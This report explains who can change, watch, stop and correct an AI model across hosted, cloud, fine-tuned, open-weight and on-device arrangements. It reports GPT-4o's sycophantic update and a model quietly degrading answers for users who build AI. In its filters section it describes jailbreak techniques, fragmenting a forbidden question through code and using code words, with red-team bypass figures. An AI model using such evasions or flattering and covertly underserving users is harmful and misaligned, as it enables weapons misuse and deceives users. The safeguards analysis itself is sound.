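# Who Controls Each Stage of an AI Model's Training and Use, and Which Safeguards That Allows

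## Training stages, the parties involved and the ways a model is supplied

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT consists mainly of weights, which are billions of numbers, learned in training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and retrain it. The developer, the organisation that trained the model, may keep the only copy and answer requests over the internet, or it may give copies to a cloud company, a phone maker or the public. That choice determines who can later change the model, monitor its use and shut it down. It also affects which safety measures keep working, because some are built into the weights and included in every copy, while others are separate software or human supervision that stays with whoever runs the service.

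A model's weights are expensive to produce, but copying them costs almost nothing. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger of these two published models took 2.1 million hours of computing time on high-end AI chips. The resulting file is 60.8 gibibytes, about the size of a large video game.

### From training data to withdrawal

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides a model's development into six stages. These stages overlap in practice, and different companies sometimes carry them out. For questions of control, it helps to divide the later stages further, because the filter, the monitoring and the power to withdraw a model can belong to different parties.

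Developers first collect text, images and other material, delete duplicates and may remove private or dangerous content so that the model has little chance to learn it. Pretraining, the first and largest training stage, then runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. It produces a "base model", which has broad knowledge but little training in how to respond to users. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage and that developers struggle to remove it afterwards. The developer has therefore largely decided what a model knows before any other party uses or modifies it.

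Post-training shapes how the model behaves, including what it refuses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company first trains the base model on ideal responses written by humans or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a prompt, reward signals rate the answer, and the training software adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. The choice and balance of signals strongly affect the model's behaviour. For a GPT-4o update in April 2025, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with several other changes that had each looked beneficial alone. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

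Later fine-tuning applies the same training process to a smaller dataset, and anyone with access can do it. A hospital might use it to improve a model's reading of X-rays, or someone else might use it to remove the model's refusals. Sometimes the changes are stored in an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and the original weights stay the same. Either way, the result is a derived model, a category that also includes models made by compressing, merging or imitating others.

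The next stages do not change the weights. A system prompt is text that the operator of a product places ahead of the user's words, and it can narrow a model's job or set its tone. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes a mathematics chatbot built this way on OpenAI's GPT-3. The application inserts each question into a template of sample exchanges, in the hope that the model will follow their pattern. In one exchange, the bot declines to name a presidential candidate because it only answers questions about mathematics. Anyone who can edit the template can restore the general-purpose model. Tools add abilities, such as searching the web or running code.

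Filters check the model's inputs and outputs and block some of them. They hide an ability without removing it from the model. The operator can also monitor many requests together to spot a pattern of abuse that no single message would reveal, and ban the account. Filters, monitoring, the prompt, the tools and the interface together turn a model into a system. GPT-5 is a model in this sense, and ChatGPT is a system that contains several models.

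The last ability is updating or withdrawing a model. The GPT-4o episode shows how quickly a company can do this when it runs every copy. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on a Friday. Late on Sunday night it changed the system prompt to reduce the worst of the behaviour, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Its tests before launch had generally looked good, and being able to reverse the update let it correct a problem they had missed.

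### The parties

The Partnership on AI is a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups. Its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023), later expanded, covers nine kinds of actor around an openly released model, from data suppliers and cloud companies to app stores and auditors. Five roles are enough for most questions about control. The developer trains the model and first supplies it. The host runs the computers on which the model answers requests. The deployer puts the model into a product or service. The device maker builds the phone or computer that may carry a copy of the model. The user types the question.

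One organisation often fills several roles. OpenAI is developer, host and deployer of ChatGPT, whereas a shop that builds a customer-service bot on another company's model is only a deployer. "Host" also needs some care, because people use the word for websites that store model files for download. Hugging Face, the best-known of these, both distributes files and runs models for people, and only the running makes it a host in the sense used here. (Laws attach their own definitions to "provider" and "deployer", which need not match these roles.)

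### Five arrangements

A model can reach its users in five main ways.

- The developer runs the model on its own service and keeps the weights. Users reach it through a website, an app or an API, which is an interface that lets other software send requests.
- The model runs in another party's cloud. The users still receive only answers, but the developer no longer operates the computers, or no longer operates them alone.
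- Under hosted fine-tuning, customers supply training data or a scoring rule, while the provider runs the training and keeps the weights. Shevlane foresaw this as modification at arm's length, with the developer vetting each proposed change.
- With open weights, anyone can download the model, whether or not the developer also publishes the data and code. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are examples.
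- On-device models run on the user's own phone or computer. The file may be an open model that the user fetched, or a closed one that arrived inside an app or operating system. The smaller gpt-oss model needs only 16 gigabytes of memory.

These ways of supplying a model can be combined. A cloud company can download an open model and sell access to it through an interface much like that of a closed service. Its customers can learn little from the interface about who else has a copy of the model.

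Researchers stopped sorting models into just "open" and "closed" some time ago. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, credit Solaiman with describing release as a gradient, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven steps on it, from models that outsiders cannot use to models whose weights, data and code are free of restrictions. A gradient doesn't capture every difference in access. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) points out that access can vary by component and by person, and can change over time, while *Beyond Release* (2025) argues that discussion has focused too much on which components a developer releases and too little on access to them. The most important step on the scale is making the weights available for public download. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*,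 draws a red line there because until then the developer can still update filters, revoke access or shut the model down.

Shevlane gave the best-known account of how to let people use a model without handing it over, an approach he calls structured access. He defines it as a controlled interaction between a model and its user that prevents harmful use and also prevents the user from escaping the restrictions by altering or rebuilding the model. He calls the restrictions on harmful use "use controls" and those on altering or rebuilding the model "modification and reproduction controls". Use controls depend on the second type, because they do little to stop a user who can make a copy of the model without them. He compares structured access to a keycard that opens only certain rooms in a building.

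Shevlane argues that it is hard to publish most of a model and hold back only the dangerous part, because know-how does not separate easily into safe and dangerous parts. His example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose outputs were often offensive. The researchers published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users could generate nothing unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of the model.

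An obvious objection to structured access is that it lets a few companies decide who may use a powerful technology when they have a commercial interest in who gets access. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access. He adds that publishing a model gives each person freedom to use it but no say over how others use it. That is a fair point about the word "democratise", but it does not help much where no outside body sets the rules, because the company then decides alone.

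### Handoff, and why publication is final

A handoff is the point at which another party gains control of a stage that the developer previously controlled. Most handoffs are partial. A developer that moves its model into a partner's cloud no longer runs the machines but may keep the right to update the model. A customer who uses hosted fine-tuning has some control over training but does not receive the resulting model as a file. A control map records these splits in a table of who can change, watch, stop and repair the model at each stage. Publishing the weights hands over control of every stage from fine-tuning onwards to everyone at once.

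Toh and Jain list what a developer can do while it hosts a model: monitor use, limit request rates, spot anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. It can do none of these for a downloaded copy of the weights, because the copy runs without contacting the developer. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (May 2026) noted that the companies behind open models do not know how people use them. Casper and colleagues compare the GPT-4o rollback with the release of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. If OpenAI stopped offering that file, existing copies would still work.

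On 25 August 2025 Microsoft published VibeVoice-TTS, which turns a script into up to 90 minutes of speech in as many as four voices. Eleven days later it removed the code, explaining on the project page, *VibeVoice* (2025), that people had used the tool in ways inconsistent with its stated intent. The page still links to one version of the weights, though the online demonstration is disabled. A separate *VibeVoice* page on Hugging Face offers a copy credited to another user's re-upload. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers takedowns a significant barrier to casual misuse, but they do not stop someone who is determined or has already downloaded the file.

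Choosing recipients carefully does not solve the problem either, because files are easy to pass on. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that one set of weights available only by application leaked to the public on 3 March 2023.

Both sides of the current argument over open weights accept all this but disagree about what should follow from it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that dozens of companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to leave such models unrestricted. In the letter, which is on Microsoft's website (Microsoft, 2026), the signatories concede that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Anthropic did not sign, but PPC Land reports that its chief executive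 has made the same observation.

Because an open release is final, a company that deploys its own copy of the model cannot lose access to it, and the model does not change unless the company changes it. ChatGPT's users had no such protection in April 2025, when OpenAI gave them a more flattering version of GPT-4o without their asking. But a company with its own copy has to find and fix such faults itself, because the developer cannot update that copy.

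### What a guarantee rests on

A guarantee is a claim that a model or service has a safety property, together with the conditions under which someone tested that claim. The claim "This model will not help anyone make a biological weapon" can be true for five different reasons, each of which can fail in a different way.

A model may be unable to help with a dangerous request because it lacks the knowledge. OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for gpt-oss to remove hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Any resulting gap is present in every copy of the model, and a new owner can't switch it off, though they can still try to teach the model the missing material. This safeguard also depends on the filtering having worked. Casper and colleagues cite one study that found filtering ineffective for gpt-oss and others in which it greatly reduced a model's knowledge of such topics.

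A model may instead have the knowledge but be trained to refuse to share it. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse requests for illicit advice, among other things. Missing knowledge and trained refusals are both safeguards built in during training, and UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that nobody can easily separate such defences from the model. But OpenAI warns in the gpt-oss model card that determined attackers could fine-tune the refusals away.

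A third possibility is that the surrounding system blocks the answer, for example with a filter that checks each reply before the user sees it. This runtime safeguard protects only people who use the model through that system. Someone who has the weights can run the model without the filter. In its model card for gpt-oss, OpenAI says companies that build on the model may have to add their own protections to match those in its products. OpenAI calls the document a model card instead of a system card because other people will build the systems that use the model.

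Sometimes the guarantee depends on who the user is. The Next Web reports that under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives vetted organisations early access to its cybersecurity models so that they can find and fix flaws, and that it keeps the weights. Because the models could do harm if others used them, safety depends on the vetting and on someone being able to refuse a customer.

The last basis is the user's promise to follow the developer's terms. OpenAI released gpt-oss with a usage policy, and other developers attach licences that forbid harmful uses. Nothing in the software changes when a user agrees to such terms. Partnership on AI points out that usually only the rights owner or its agent can enforce a licence, and the model may be circulating where the owner can't monitor it. It also warns that a strict licence can push people towards models with fewer conditions, and so away from the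 safest ones.

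## Mapping who can change, watch and stop a model

A control map has one row for each stage of a model's training and use. Its four columns list who can change that stage, who can see what happens there, who can stop it, and who can undo a mistake. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that no single party in the supply chain has a complete picture of how the system works, so filling in the map usually means asking suppliers.

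### Filling in the map

The rows follow the stages from pretraining to withdrawal. A stage needs a row if somebody could carry it out, even if nobody plans to. For example, a company with its own copy of a model can fine-tune it, whether or not it intends to.

Finding out who can change a model means finding every copy of its weights. Who can watch it depends on who holds the records and whether anyone reads them. An organisation can often see no further than the companies it has contracts with, a limit that Cobbe and colleagues call the "accountability horizon", according to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026). The US standards agency NIST held workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Rao, Keller and colleagues report in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026) that organisations share too little information about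 incidents and model components. They list who should do the monitoring as an open question.

A map of who can stop a model should specify whether they can stop one user, one product or every copy. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a plan for responding to incidents with advanced models, treats continued control over access as a prerequisite for restricting a model after release. Undoing a mistake also requires someone to have a sound earlier version and a way to deliver it, and the recipients must install it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that the host of a closed model can roll out a fix to everyone, but a fix to an open model works only where downstream developers choose to adopt it.

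Here is an invented example. A developer trains a medical-advice assistant, and pharmacy chains and clinics, the deployers, use it on 100,000 tablets. The model runs in a cloud company's data centre, and the cloud company holds a copy of the weights that it can open. The control map would look like this:

| Stage | Who can change it | Who can see it | Who can stop it | Who can undo a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
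| Pretraining and post-training | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, by training a new version |
| Fine-tuning of the hosted copy | Cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company, by restoring the original file |
| System prompt and tools | Deployer, cloud company | Deployer, cloud company | Deployer, cloud company | Deployer |
| Filters | Cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company |
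| Answering requests | Cloud company | Cloud company, deployer | Cloud company, deployer | Nobody, once a patient has acted on the answer |
| Updates and withdrawal | Developer supplies the update, cloud company installs it | Both | Cloud company | Cloud company, if it kept the earlier version |

### Power, permission and duty

Each cell records what a party is technically able to do now, with the files, passwords and staff it already has. Contractual permission and legal duty belong in separate notes beside each cell.

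In the example, the cloud company has the model file, so it could fine-tune the model even though the contract forbids it. The model's trained-in refusals are therefore safe from tampering only if the company honors the contract and keeps the file secure. A map based on the contract would wrongly show that nobody can fine-tune the model, leading readers to conclude that the refusals are safe.

A contract can oblige a partner to correct a model without giving the developer the power to do so itself. *Deployment Corrections* recommends that developers require any partner holding the weights to carry out the developer's corrections. Such a clause is worth having, but it does not let the developer log in to the partner's machines. The cell should therefore still name the partner, and the note beside it should give the deadline the partner has agreed to.

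Legal duty can fall on a party with little power over the fault. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) describes a Canadian airline that had to pay a customer $812.02 because its chatbot had contradicted its bereavement policy. The airline could at least have switched the chatbot off, but finding the cause of a fault is harder for a deployer. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (2026) notes that deployers typically cannot see the decisions made during development, even though they carry the main accountability once the system is in use. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that separating responsibility from practical control can undermine risk management, and that some software providers have done this by pushing responsibility onto end users. When the duty and the power in a cell belong to different parties, the mismatch is best resolved before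 signing, either by moving the duty or the power or by obtaining a promise that a court would enforce.

### Tracing a guarantee to its stages

A reader can use a completed map to check whether a safety claim still holds after a handoff. The reader writes down the claim and the conditions under which it was tested, lists every stage that had to work to produce the test result, and looks up who controls each one after the handoff. The claim still holds if the new controller cannot undo those stages, or if someone with both the means and the duty to maintain them does so.

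Suppose the developer of the invented assistant claims that it never recommends more than the maximum dose for a patient's weight. The developer tested this on its own service. It had used post-training to teach the model to ask for the patient's weight, written a system prompt with instructions to calculate in kilograms, and added a separate program that compared each dose with a table of limits. If the developer publishes the model's weights, they include only the effect of post-training, which anyone can remove with further training. The claim no longer holds for the downloaded model, even if the test results were correct.

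A claim that someone "cannot undo" a safeguard has to cover accidents as well as attacks. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. The claim holds up better when it rests on the model lacking certain knowledge, but they point out that a search tool can supply that knowledge while the model is running, so the trace must include the model's tools. "Cannot" means "cannot without a certain amount of data, money and skill", and the map should state how much of each the developer's test allowed for.

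For someone else to maintain a guarantee, they need both the means and a duty to do so. A hospital that runs the downloaded assistant behind its own dose-checking program has the means, and it has a duty of care to its patients. The guarantee can then continue, but the hospital is now responsible for it and it needs a new test. A volunteer who offers a similar program online has the means but no duty, and may stop updating it at any time. A regulator without access to the hospital's system has a duty but lacks the means.

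### One dangerous dose under five arrangements

When a parent enters a child's weight in pounds, the invented assistant sometimes treats the number as kilograms. A child of 44 pounds weighs about 20 kilograms, so the right dose of a medicine given at 15 milligrams per kilogram is 300 milligrams. When the assistant makes this mistake, it recommends 660 milligrams. The error comes from the model's weights, but a filter can catch it.

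The number of tablets is the same under each arrangement. The figures for how many tablets the correction reaches are also invented, to illustrate how a correction spreads. They are not estimates of how often deployers update.

| Arrangement | Who learns of the fault | Who can correct it | Tablets reached, out of 100,000 | What remains uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | The developer, from its records or a complaint | The developer | 90,000 at first, then all 100,000 once it also fixes an older version | Doses that parents have already given or written down |
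| Another company's cloud | The cloud company and deployers; the developer if they tell it | The developer retrains the model, and the cloud company installs it | 70,000 | 30,000 tablets whose deployers have frozen the version they tested |
| Hosted fine-tuning | The customer whose version gave the dose, and the developer if it checks | The developer adds a filter; each customer must have its own version retrained | 100,000 by the filter, 60,000 by retraining | 40,000 tablets with the fault still in the weights behind the filter |
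| Open weights | Whoever runs the copy; the developer only through reports | Anyone, for their own copy | 35,000 | 65,000 tablets, including 15,000 with derived models that the developer's new file does not fix |
| On the device | The user; the developer if the user or the tablet reports it | The developer, through an app update | 85,000 | 15,000 tablets that are offline, full or too old for the update |

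With hosted fine-tuning, the totals for stopping the fault and removing it differ, because customers built their versions on the faulty model and repairing the original doesn't fix those versions until customers retrain them. The filter protects customers in the meantime, but if it misses some phrasing of the question, 40,000 tablets can still give the wrong dose.

In the cloud arrangement, the 30,000 tablets remain at risk because their deployers took the reasonable precaution of freezing the version so that nobody could change it without a fresh check. The cloud company could shut that version down, but this would leave those pharmacies without an assistant.

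In the open-weight case, nobody could produce the figure of 35,000. The developer might count downloads of the corrected file, but a single download may serve one tablet, ten thousand or none. In *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang suggest that developers watch public forums and set up channels for reporting problems. Tse and colleagues add monitoring publicly hosted derived models and sharing early warnings. These methods can reveal a fault, but not how many copies still have it.

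Central control can delay a correction or spread a fault. A clinic with its own copy can correct the dose the same day without asking anyone, while a clinic on the developer's service can only report the fault, check the answers itself or stop using the assistant. If the developer is slow or disputes the report, all 100,000 tablets keep giving the wrong dose. A bad update would reach them as quickly as a good one, as happened to ChatGPT's users in April 2025.

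### Where maps go wrong

A usage policy does not belong in the "who can stop it" column. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) says that licences for open models are hard to enforce even when the developer learns of a violation, because they rely on copyright and it is unclear whether copyright covers model weights. It also says that private companies are still likely to comply because of the legal risk, so a policy may strongly influence a pharmacy chain even though it is not a technical barrier.

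The company that hosts a model may not have developed it. If a pharmacist reports the dangerous dose to a cloud company that resells an open model, that company can filter the answer or shut down its own service, but the developer and the users of every other copy may not hear about the problem. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) notes that a single chatbot may also let its user choose between several models. The map therefore needs to name the developer of each one.

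Old versions are easy to miss because people tend to draw one map per product. The 10,000 tablets that the developer's first correction missed ran the same product as the others but used an earlier model. Each version still in use and each known derived model needs its own rows. Tse and colleagues report that restrictions on use do not reliably carry over when people modify an open model and upload the result.

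People also mistake a test of the developer's service for a test of the bare weights, and the word "model" makes this easier to do. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* generally counts safeguards written as ordinary software as part of the model, unless the model's creator obtained them elsewhere. That may be convenient for listing suppliers, but on a control map it hides the most important fact about a handoff, which is that a copy of the weights does not contain that software. Tse and colleagues would assess a closed model as the provider intends to run it, with its prompts and monitoring in place, and an open one by the most that a well-resourced group could get out of it through fine-tuning. They also want developers to repeat the relevant tests when the release method changes, even if the weights stay the same.

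### Frameworks that divide responsibility

Several organisations have published ways to divide responsibility along the supply chain. A control map differs from most of these because it records who is able to act rather than who should.

Srikumar and colleagues' paper for the Partnership on AI, written after a workshop held with GitHub in April 2024, sorts 15 safety measures under "prevent", "detect" and "respond" and names the parties best placed to carry out each one. Like the control map, it describes limits on what a party can control. A website that runs a model for its visitors can monitor them, but it may be unable to monitor people who download the file. Because it enforces its rules through user accounts, it has more control over people who upload models than over those who download them. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline, describes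 what eight kinds of party can do, from computing companies to the public. It focuses on the original developers, who know most about the model's design and decide how others first get access.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) comes closest to the layout of a control map. It has a grid of parties against stages, where each cell gives a party's level of responsibility or involvement at that stage. The grid includes the communities a system affects, which seldom appear on a control map because they control nothing.

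The sharpest disagreement is with the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), whose framework divides an AI system into five layers, from business use down to the model's supplier, and requires exactly one accountable party for each activity. This rule is meant to prevent blame-shifting after an incident, when the model's supplier blames the configuration, the cloud company blames its customer and the application team blames the model's limitations. In CoSAI's example, an attacker tricks a chatbot into revealing personal data. The model's supplier is accountable for the model's susceptibility to the trick, the cloud company for keeping its customers' systems apart, the application's developer for the missing checks, and the organisation using the chatbot for deciding what data it could reach.

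That division is clear, but it makes some parties accountable for things they cannot control. CoSAI's general table makes the model's supplier accountable for fine-tuning and customisation, which a developer that has published its weights can neither see nor prevent. When a customer runs an open model on rented machines, CoSAI assigns the safeguards and monitoring to the customer, who controls them. But it also makes that customer fully accountable for governing the training data, and someone who downloads Llama cannot change what Meta trained it on. It is safer to map who controls what first, and then assign each duty to a party that can perform it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) comes closer to this, because it holds a company that builds AI applications accountable for controls within its own infrastructure and products.

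Tse and colleagues, from the social enterprise Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, took an existing set of safety procedures and marked those that assume the developer can restrict access, monitor use or withdraw a release. They then wrote versions of those procedures that do not depend on such control. They do not settle who is responsible when someone modifies an open model to do harm.

A control map also leaves out compensation. The map's "undo" column covers only the faulty model, not who should compensate the family of a child who was given 660 milligrams. The OECD's voluntary *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) sets out six steps for companies, the last of which is to provide or cooperate in remediation where appropriate.

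## Keeping the model on the developer's own servers

When the developer runs the model itself, the control map lists it in almost every cell. It can change the model, stop an answer halfway through, close an account and, unless it has promised a customer otherwise, read the traffic. The deployer controls the instructions it writes, the extra checks it adds and who can use its product.

### The path of one request

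Suppose a pharmacist asks the invented medical assistant about a child's dose, and the pharmacy chain's software sends the question to the developer's API. The request includes a key that identifies the chain's account. The developer's computers check that the key is valid and that the account may use this model. The developer usually has no information about the pharmacist.

The chain's software has already put its system prompt ahead of the question. In the developer's own app, the developer would have written that prompt. An input filter, usually a smaller AI model, then scores the text for signs of danger. If the text passes, the model begins to answer, and an output filter scores the answer as the model writes it, so the service can stop it partway through. The user may still get an answer after a block. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that when a filter blocks a request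 to Claude Fable 5, one of the company's strongest models, the service tells the user and sends the request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

The service normally records the question and the answer in a log. Automated systems later search the log for patterns, and staff review some of the results. The developer may then warn the pharmacy chain, or restrict or ban its account. A ban would cut off every pharmacy in the chain.

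Some of the times in this table come from published cases, and the others are rough estimates.

| Step | What the developer can change | How quickly | What the deployer controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account check | Who may have an account and which models it can reach | At once for one account, longer if the check needs new facts about customers | Who may use its product |
| System prompt | The prompt in the developer's own apps | Hours | The prompt it sends through the API |
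| Input filter | Blocked topics, strictness, the filter itself | At once for strictness, weeks for a retrained filter | An extra filter of its own |
| Model | The weights and the versions on offer | About a day to restore an earlier version, much longer to train a new one | Which of the offered versions it uses |
| Output filter | Blocked topics, strictness, the filter itself | At once for strictness, weeks for a retrained filter | Its own check on answers, such as a table of dose limits |
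| Logging | What the log contains and how long it lasts | As fast as contracts allow | Its own logs, and sometimes the developer's retention period |
| Later review | What the automated systems look for and what staff read | Days | How it responds to alerts |
| Account action | Warnings, limits, suspensions, bans | At once | Action against its own users |

A deployer often cannot tell which of these steps shaped an answer. The programmer Simon Willison covered one such case on his weblog. In Fable 5's system card, the document describing its tests and safeguards, Anthropic disclosed that it would identify requests "targeting frontier LLM development" and "limit effectiveness" without notifying the user. People building AI models, including Anthropic's rivals, could therefore have received deliberately worse answers. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and said that flagged requests would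 visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. Anyone who had tested Fable 5 on such work before the change might have mistaken the restriction for a lack of ability.

### How well the filters work

Anthropic has published detailed figures on how well some of its filters resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. These filters target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

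The first version, which Anthropic described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had one filter for the user's input and another for the model's output. The company trained both on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written description of harmful and permitted content. Staff could cover a new threat by changing the description and generating new examples. But *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the paper on its successor, reports that the first version required 23% more computation and refused 0.38% of real traffic.

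Cunningham and colleagues, who also work at Anthropic, reported two ways around the older filters. An attacker could scatter pieces of a forbidden question through a computer program and ask the model to reassemble them, so that no single piece triggered the input filter. The attacker could also ask the model to answer in code words, for example by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that the answer looked harmless to a filter that checked it without the question. An attacker who gets past the filters in these ways may get a worse answer. When the researchers applied two attacks of this general kind to Claude Opus 4, its score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74% to 49% under one and to 32% under the other.

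The 2026 system judges each answer together with its question. To reduce the computation needed, it starts with a "probe", a very small calculation on the numbers that the model produces internally as it writes. The probe checks everything and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger filter. The system then decides using a weighted average of the two scores. Running a probe requires access to the model's internal state. Deployers using the API don't have that access, so they would have to pay for a separate model to check each exchange.

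Anthropic tested four designs, including a rebuilt version of the older one. It paid people to attack them using eight test questions. A bypass counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the eight, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| Design | High-risk bypasses found | Share of real traffic refused | Added computing cost (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
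| Older design, rebuilt | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100 |
| One filter that reads question and answer together | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a larger filter | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest gain is the lower cost. If the rebuilt older design cost about as much to run as the original, the new system adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model. Refusals improved less than comparing 0.38% with 0.05% suggests, because the rebuilt older design already refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

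The evidence on attacks is encouraging but limited. One of 198,000 attempts succeeded, a rate of 0.005 per thousand, and two more successes would have raised it to 0.015, close to the older design's 0.019. Nobody in the programme found a universal jailbreak (one that gets detailed answers to all eight questions) for the final system or the third design. But expert attackers outside the programme did find one for the third design, with substantial effort and automated tools.

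These figures don't apply to other subjects. For cybersecurity, Anthropic gave Fable 5 a wide "safety margin", so its filters deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless. After a bypass in June 2026, the company trained a new filter that stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless requests during routine coding. For biology, Anthropic expects its retrained filter to flag many fewer harmless requests than at launch. A developer that runs the service can tighten or loosen its filters without changing the model.

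### Why most alerts are false

Even a good filter produces mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, 100 of them harmful, and its filter detects 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Each day, the filter would catch 95 harmful requests and flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged requests would be harmful.

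Even if a better filter cut the false-alarm rate to 0.05%, there would still be about 5,000 false alerts a day alongside the 95 true ones.

That may be acceptable for blocking a single answer, since a harmless user can rephrase the question or get a weaker model's reply. But banning every account after one alert could shut out as many as 10,000 innocent accounts a day to catch at most 95 guilty ones. Having people read every alert first is also impractical, because at three minutes each, 10,095 alerts take about 500 hours, a day's work for more than 60 reviewers.

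A second check helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose it dismisses 99% of the false alerts and keeps 90% of the true ones. Reviewers would then receive about 100 false alerts and 86 true ones, a manageable number. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of a probe and a separate filter were more independent than those of two separate filters, and that combining the probe with a filter stopped more attacks.

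Looking at accounts instead of single requests can help even more. Suppose the 10 million requests come from 200,000 accounts sending 50 each, and false alarms occur at random. On a given day, about 240 innocent accounts would have two or more alerts, and only about 4 would have three or more. An attacker who sent 20 harmful requests would almost certainly have at least three.

Some users trigger more false alarms than others because of their work. A toxicologist or a security engineer may trigger the filter every working day. Someone therefore needs to read the conversations before banning an account with many alerts, which is possible only if they were stored.

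### Customers who want nothing kept

Many companies, especially in regulated industries, want their AI supplier to keep none of their prompts and answers, which suppliers call zero data retention. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. Approved customers can have their content left out of these logs, but are then responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's policies. OpenAI still keeps some content, such as images that a filter flags as possible child sexual abuse material, which it holds for manual review.

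Filters still work under these terms because they need the text only while the model is answering, but the developer loses checks that need it afterwards. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that the company's existing safety systems for such customers evaluate each interaction individually, although some serious risks become visible only across several. OpenAI's staff also cannot open a flagged conversation to check whether the flag was correct.

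Anthropic adopted a stricter policy in June 2026, requiring customers of Fable 5 to accept 30 days' data retention. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) concedes that the policy has real drawbacks for customer relations, but defends it as a way to research and counter jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that the most sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, and that thieves have used stolen customer credentials, which is hard to detect without watching for abnormal traffic. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the rule now applies to its strongest models wherever it offers them, including through other companies' clouds. Eligible customers can have zero retention for a limited time, but real-time filters and account enforcement still apply to them.

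Both companies are now introducing systems in which software, rather than the developer's staff, reads the stored conversations. With Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a customer can keep the logs in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic and send any alerts to the customer, whose staff investigate them. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing also links related interactions. It sends the full alert to the customer and only the alert's category and severity to OpenAI. To appeal OpenAI's decision, a customer can share the conversation.

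These designs split the control map's "who can see it" cell between the developer and the customer. This works well for a bank whose key a thief has stolen, because the bank wants to know and can act. It works less well when the customer is dishonest, because the first person to read Anthropic's alert may have a reason to ignore it. OpenAI keeps a category and a severity score that it can act on, but these may not distinguish a toxicologist from a poisoner. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention for particular models and customers with prior written notice.

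Outsiders can seldom check how good a developer's monitoring is. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 assessment of the danger from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their review relatively lightweight and say they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. They did not have the fuller access that Anthropic later announced for independent evaluators.

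The monitoring appendix in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers use inside the company, not customers' traffic. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it, but did neither. After Anthropic gave feedback before publication, METR made minor changes to its wording and method but did not change its conclusions. A buyer relying on a developer's monitoring would do well to ask for the results of an outside test as well as a description of the monitoring.

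### One model with different safeguards

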